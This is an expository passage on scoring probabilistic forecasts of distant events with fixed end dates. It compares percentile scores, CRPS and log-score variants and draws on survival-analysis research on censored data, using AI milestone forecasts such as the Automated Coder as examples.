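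A scorer can apply an end date to a forecast given only as percentiles, without guessing how the forecaster spread the probability between them. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Under the standard percentile score, the penalty for the 10th percentile is 0.1 for each year the event comes after it and 0.9 for each year the event comes before it. These weights are swapped for the 90th percentile, and both are 0.5 for the median. If the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2034, the three penalties are 0.65, 0.75 and 5.1 years, so most of the total comes from the 2085 figure. With an end date of 2035, the 90th percentile becomes 2035 and its penalty falls to 0.1 years.

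### Why the event must not set the scoring date

Scoring a milestone forecast on the day the milestone arrives gives a perfect score to a forecaster who was certain that it would never happen. Every date before that day resolves as a no, so the score is again the sum of $F(z)^2$, which is 0 for that forecaster.

Scoring only the milestones that have already happened, with the ordinary CRPS, causes the opposite error. Taggart and colleagues show this with a simulation of 10,000 products that each fail after three random waits, which average three months, two months and one month. The best forecaster knows the first two waits and the correct distribution of the third. Two others also know the first two waits, but one expects the third to average half its true average and the other expects three times its true average. A fourth knows only the first wait and the correct distributions of the other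 two.

| Method (lower is better) | Best forecaster | Expects failure too early | Expects failure too late | Knows only the first wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS, all failures known | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 | 0.949 |
| Ordinary CRPS, only failures in the first 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 | 0.841 |
| CRPS with an end date of 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 | 0.440 |
| CRPS with an end date of 12 months | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 | 0.920 |

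About 21% of the products failed in the first four months. If only those are scored, the forecaster who expects failure too early comes first, because all of the scored products failed early. Similarly, a review of only the AI milestones that have already happened favours people who expected everything soon. With a fixed end date, the best forecaster comes first at both 6 and 12 months, but the two weakest swap places, so the choice of end date can still decide a comparison between imperfect forecasts.

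Yes/no questions about a deadline have the same problem. Suppose a question asks whether an event will happen within two years, and a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it happens exactly one year in and no chance that it happens at any other time. The platform averages each forecaster's log score over the time the question is open. If the event happens, the first-year forecast makes up the whole average, but if it doesn't, that forecast makes up only half, because the question stays open for a second year. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 67% in the first year instead of 50%.

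Metaculus avoids this by averaging the score over the full period the question was scheduled to be open and counting the time after an early resolution as zero. The first year then makes up half the average whether or not the question resolves early, and the best report is 50%. Metaculus describes each day as a separate question whose weight the platform must set in advance.

A scorer who doesn't want to wait for a single distant end date can announce several, such as the start of 2028, 2030 and 2035. The CRPS up to 2030 is the CRPS up to 2028 plus the part for the two years in between. The scorer should still report the scores for all the dates, because stopping at the first date on which a favoured forecaster leads would again make the scoring date depend on the outcome.

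### The log score with an end date

The log score with an end date is

$$\mathrm{LogS}_\tau(F,y)=\begin{cases}-\ln f(y)&\text{if the event happened before }\tau,\\-\ln\big(1-F(\tau)\big)&\text{if it did not.}\end{cases}$$

In the second case, the score uses the total probability that the forecast puts after the end date, including the probability of "never", so it doesn't become infinite just because the event might not happen.

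Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is proper. They split the expected loss from a wrong forecast into two parts. One is the loss on whether the event happens by $\tau$. The other is the loss on its timing if it does, multiplied by the probability that it does. Neither part can be negative, and both are zero for an honest forecast.

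Until the milestone happens, this score is easy to compute from a simulation. In the example, seven of the ten runs have no arrival before 2030, so the log score at that date is $-\ln0.7=0.36$. With 1,000 runs, the simulation error would be about 0.02. The estimate is unreliable only if nearly all the simulated arrivals fall before the end date and the event has not happened by then.

Once the event has happened, the log score requires a density again. No run reaches the milestone in 2033, so the log score is infinite if we count runs by year. If we count by two-year periods, one run falls in 2032–2033, which gives a density of 0.05 per year and a log score of 3.00. A kernel estimate can't use the two runs without a date, so we smooth the other eight and multiply the density by 0.8, which gives a log score of 2.97. The two finite scores are close, but they come from only eight dates, and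 the estimation error would be much larger in the forecast's tail.

Metaculus treats dates outside a question's range as this rule does. If the event comes after the upper bound, Metaculus scores the forecast as an answer to "will it be above the upper bound?", using the probability the forecaster put there. The upper bound, which Metaculus sets when the question opens, serves as the end date. Inside the range, a forecaster who has only simulation runs must first smooth them into a density. Metaculus's floor limits the harm from smoothing, but the CRPS with an end date needs no smoothing.

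### Evidence from survival analysis

Medical statisticians have faced this problem for decades, because many patients are still alive when a study ends. They call such observations right-censored, meaning the event comes after the last date on record. Several of the scores they use for such data turned out to be improper.

*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a survival-CRPS and claimed that it was proper. If the event has not happened by the end date, the survival-CRPS is the sum of $F(z)^2$ up to that date, as in Taggart and colleagues' rule. If it has happened, the survival-CRPS is the ordinary CRPS, with no end date. Probability after the end date therefore worsens the score when the event happens and doesn't improve it when the event doesn't happen. Rindt and colleagues point out that with a fixed end date, the forecaster does best by claiming that the event is certain to happen by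 then. In one of their simulations, the true distribution had a survival-CRPS of 3.88 and a false one had a better score of 1.65. In the ten-run example, the survival-CRPS at the 2036 end date would also be infinite, because the event happened and the forecast gave 20% to "never".

The integrated Brier score, which is widely used in medicine, gives extra weight to some patients to make up for those who dropped out. Rindt and colleagues show that it can favour a wrong forecast when the chance of dropping out depends on the patient's characteristics. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) find a further problem when some patients never have the event and some would never drop out. Suppose that 20% of patients never have the event and half would never drop out. At the date in question, the true chance of being event-free is 50% and the chance of still being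 under observation is 80%. By their formula, a forecaster would then get the best expected score by reporting 43% instead of 50%.

Their formula for the expected score leaves out patients who have neither date, which causes the bias. They warn that the log score can become improper for the same reason. A milestone question with a fixed end date avoids this problem, because every question still open on that date has a last date on record. Rindt and colleagues' proof for the log score covers this case. In Zobolas and colleagues' simulations, with 10 to 10,000 patients each, a wrong forecast never got a significantly better log score than the true one. They also found that the size of the log score depends on how finely the scorer divides time to estimate a density, so a scorer should use the same periods for every forecaster.

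*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends the Brier score and several other rules to censored data, but the weights in those rules depend on the true distribution of event times, which nobody knows. Jonkers and colleagues tested five rules with weights computed from each forecaster's own distribution instead. Three of the rules ranked the true forecast last of five when the other four forecasts exploited this substitution. Jonkers and colleagues' own rules, whose weights don't depend on the forecast, ranked the true forecast first in all four of their settings.

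With a fixed end date, no weights are necessary. They become necessary when questions close at unpredictable times, for example because a company stops reporting the quantity in question. Write $Q(z)$ for the probability that a question is still open at date $z$. If the event happens at $y$ while the question is open, Jonkers and colleagues' version of the CRPS is

$$\int_0^y F(z)^2\,dz+\int_y^\infty\frac{Q(z)}{Q(y)}\big(1-F(z)\big)^2\,dz.$$

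If the question closes at $y$, before the event happens, the score includes only the first integral. Each date after the event therefore counts in proportion to the chance that the question would still have been open.

The rule is proper only if the closing date is independent of the event date, given what the forecasters know. That is doubtful for AI milestones, because a government may be most likely to slow AI development when a milestone seems close. If a slowdown voids the questions, as it would void the AI Futures Project's conditional forecasts, the remaining questions are not a fair sample. Jonkers and colleagues note that scorers generally can't tell the size of the resulting error from the data alone. A scorer can avoid the problem by keeping the question open through a slowdown and counting the milestone as "not by the end date" if it doesn't arrive in time. Forecasters have to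 know this beforehand, because they then need to forecast the chance of a slowdown as well as the pace of research.
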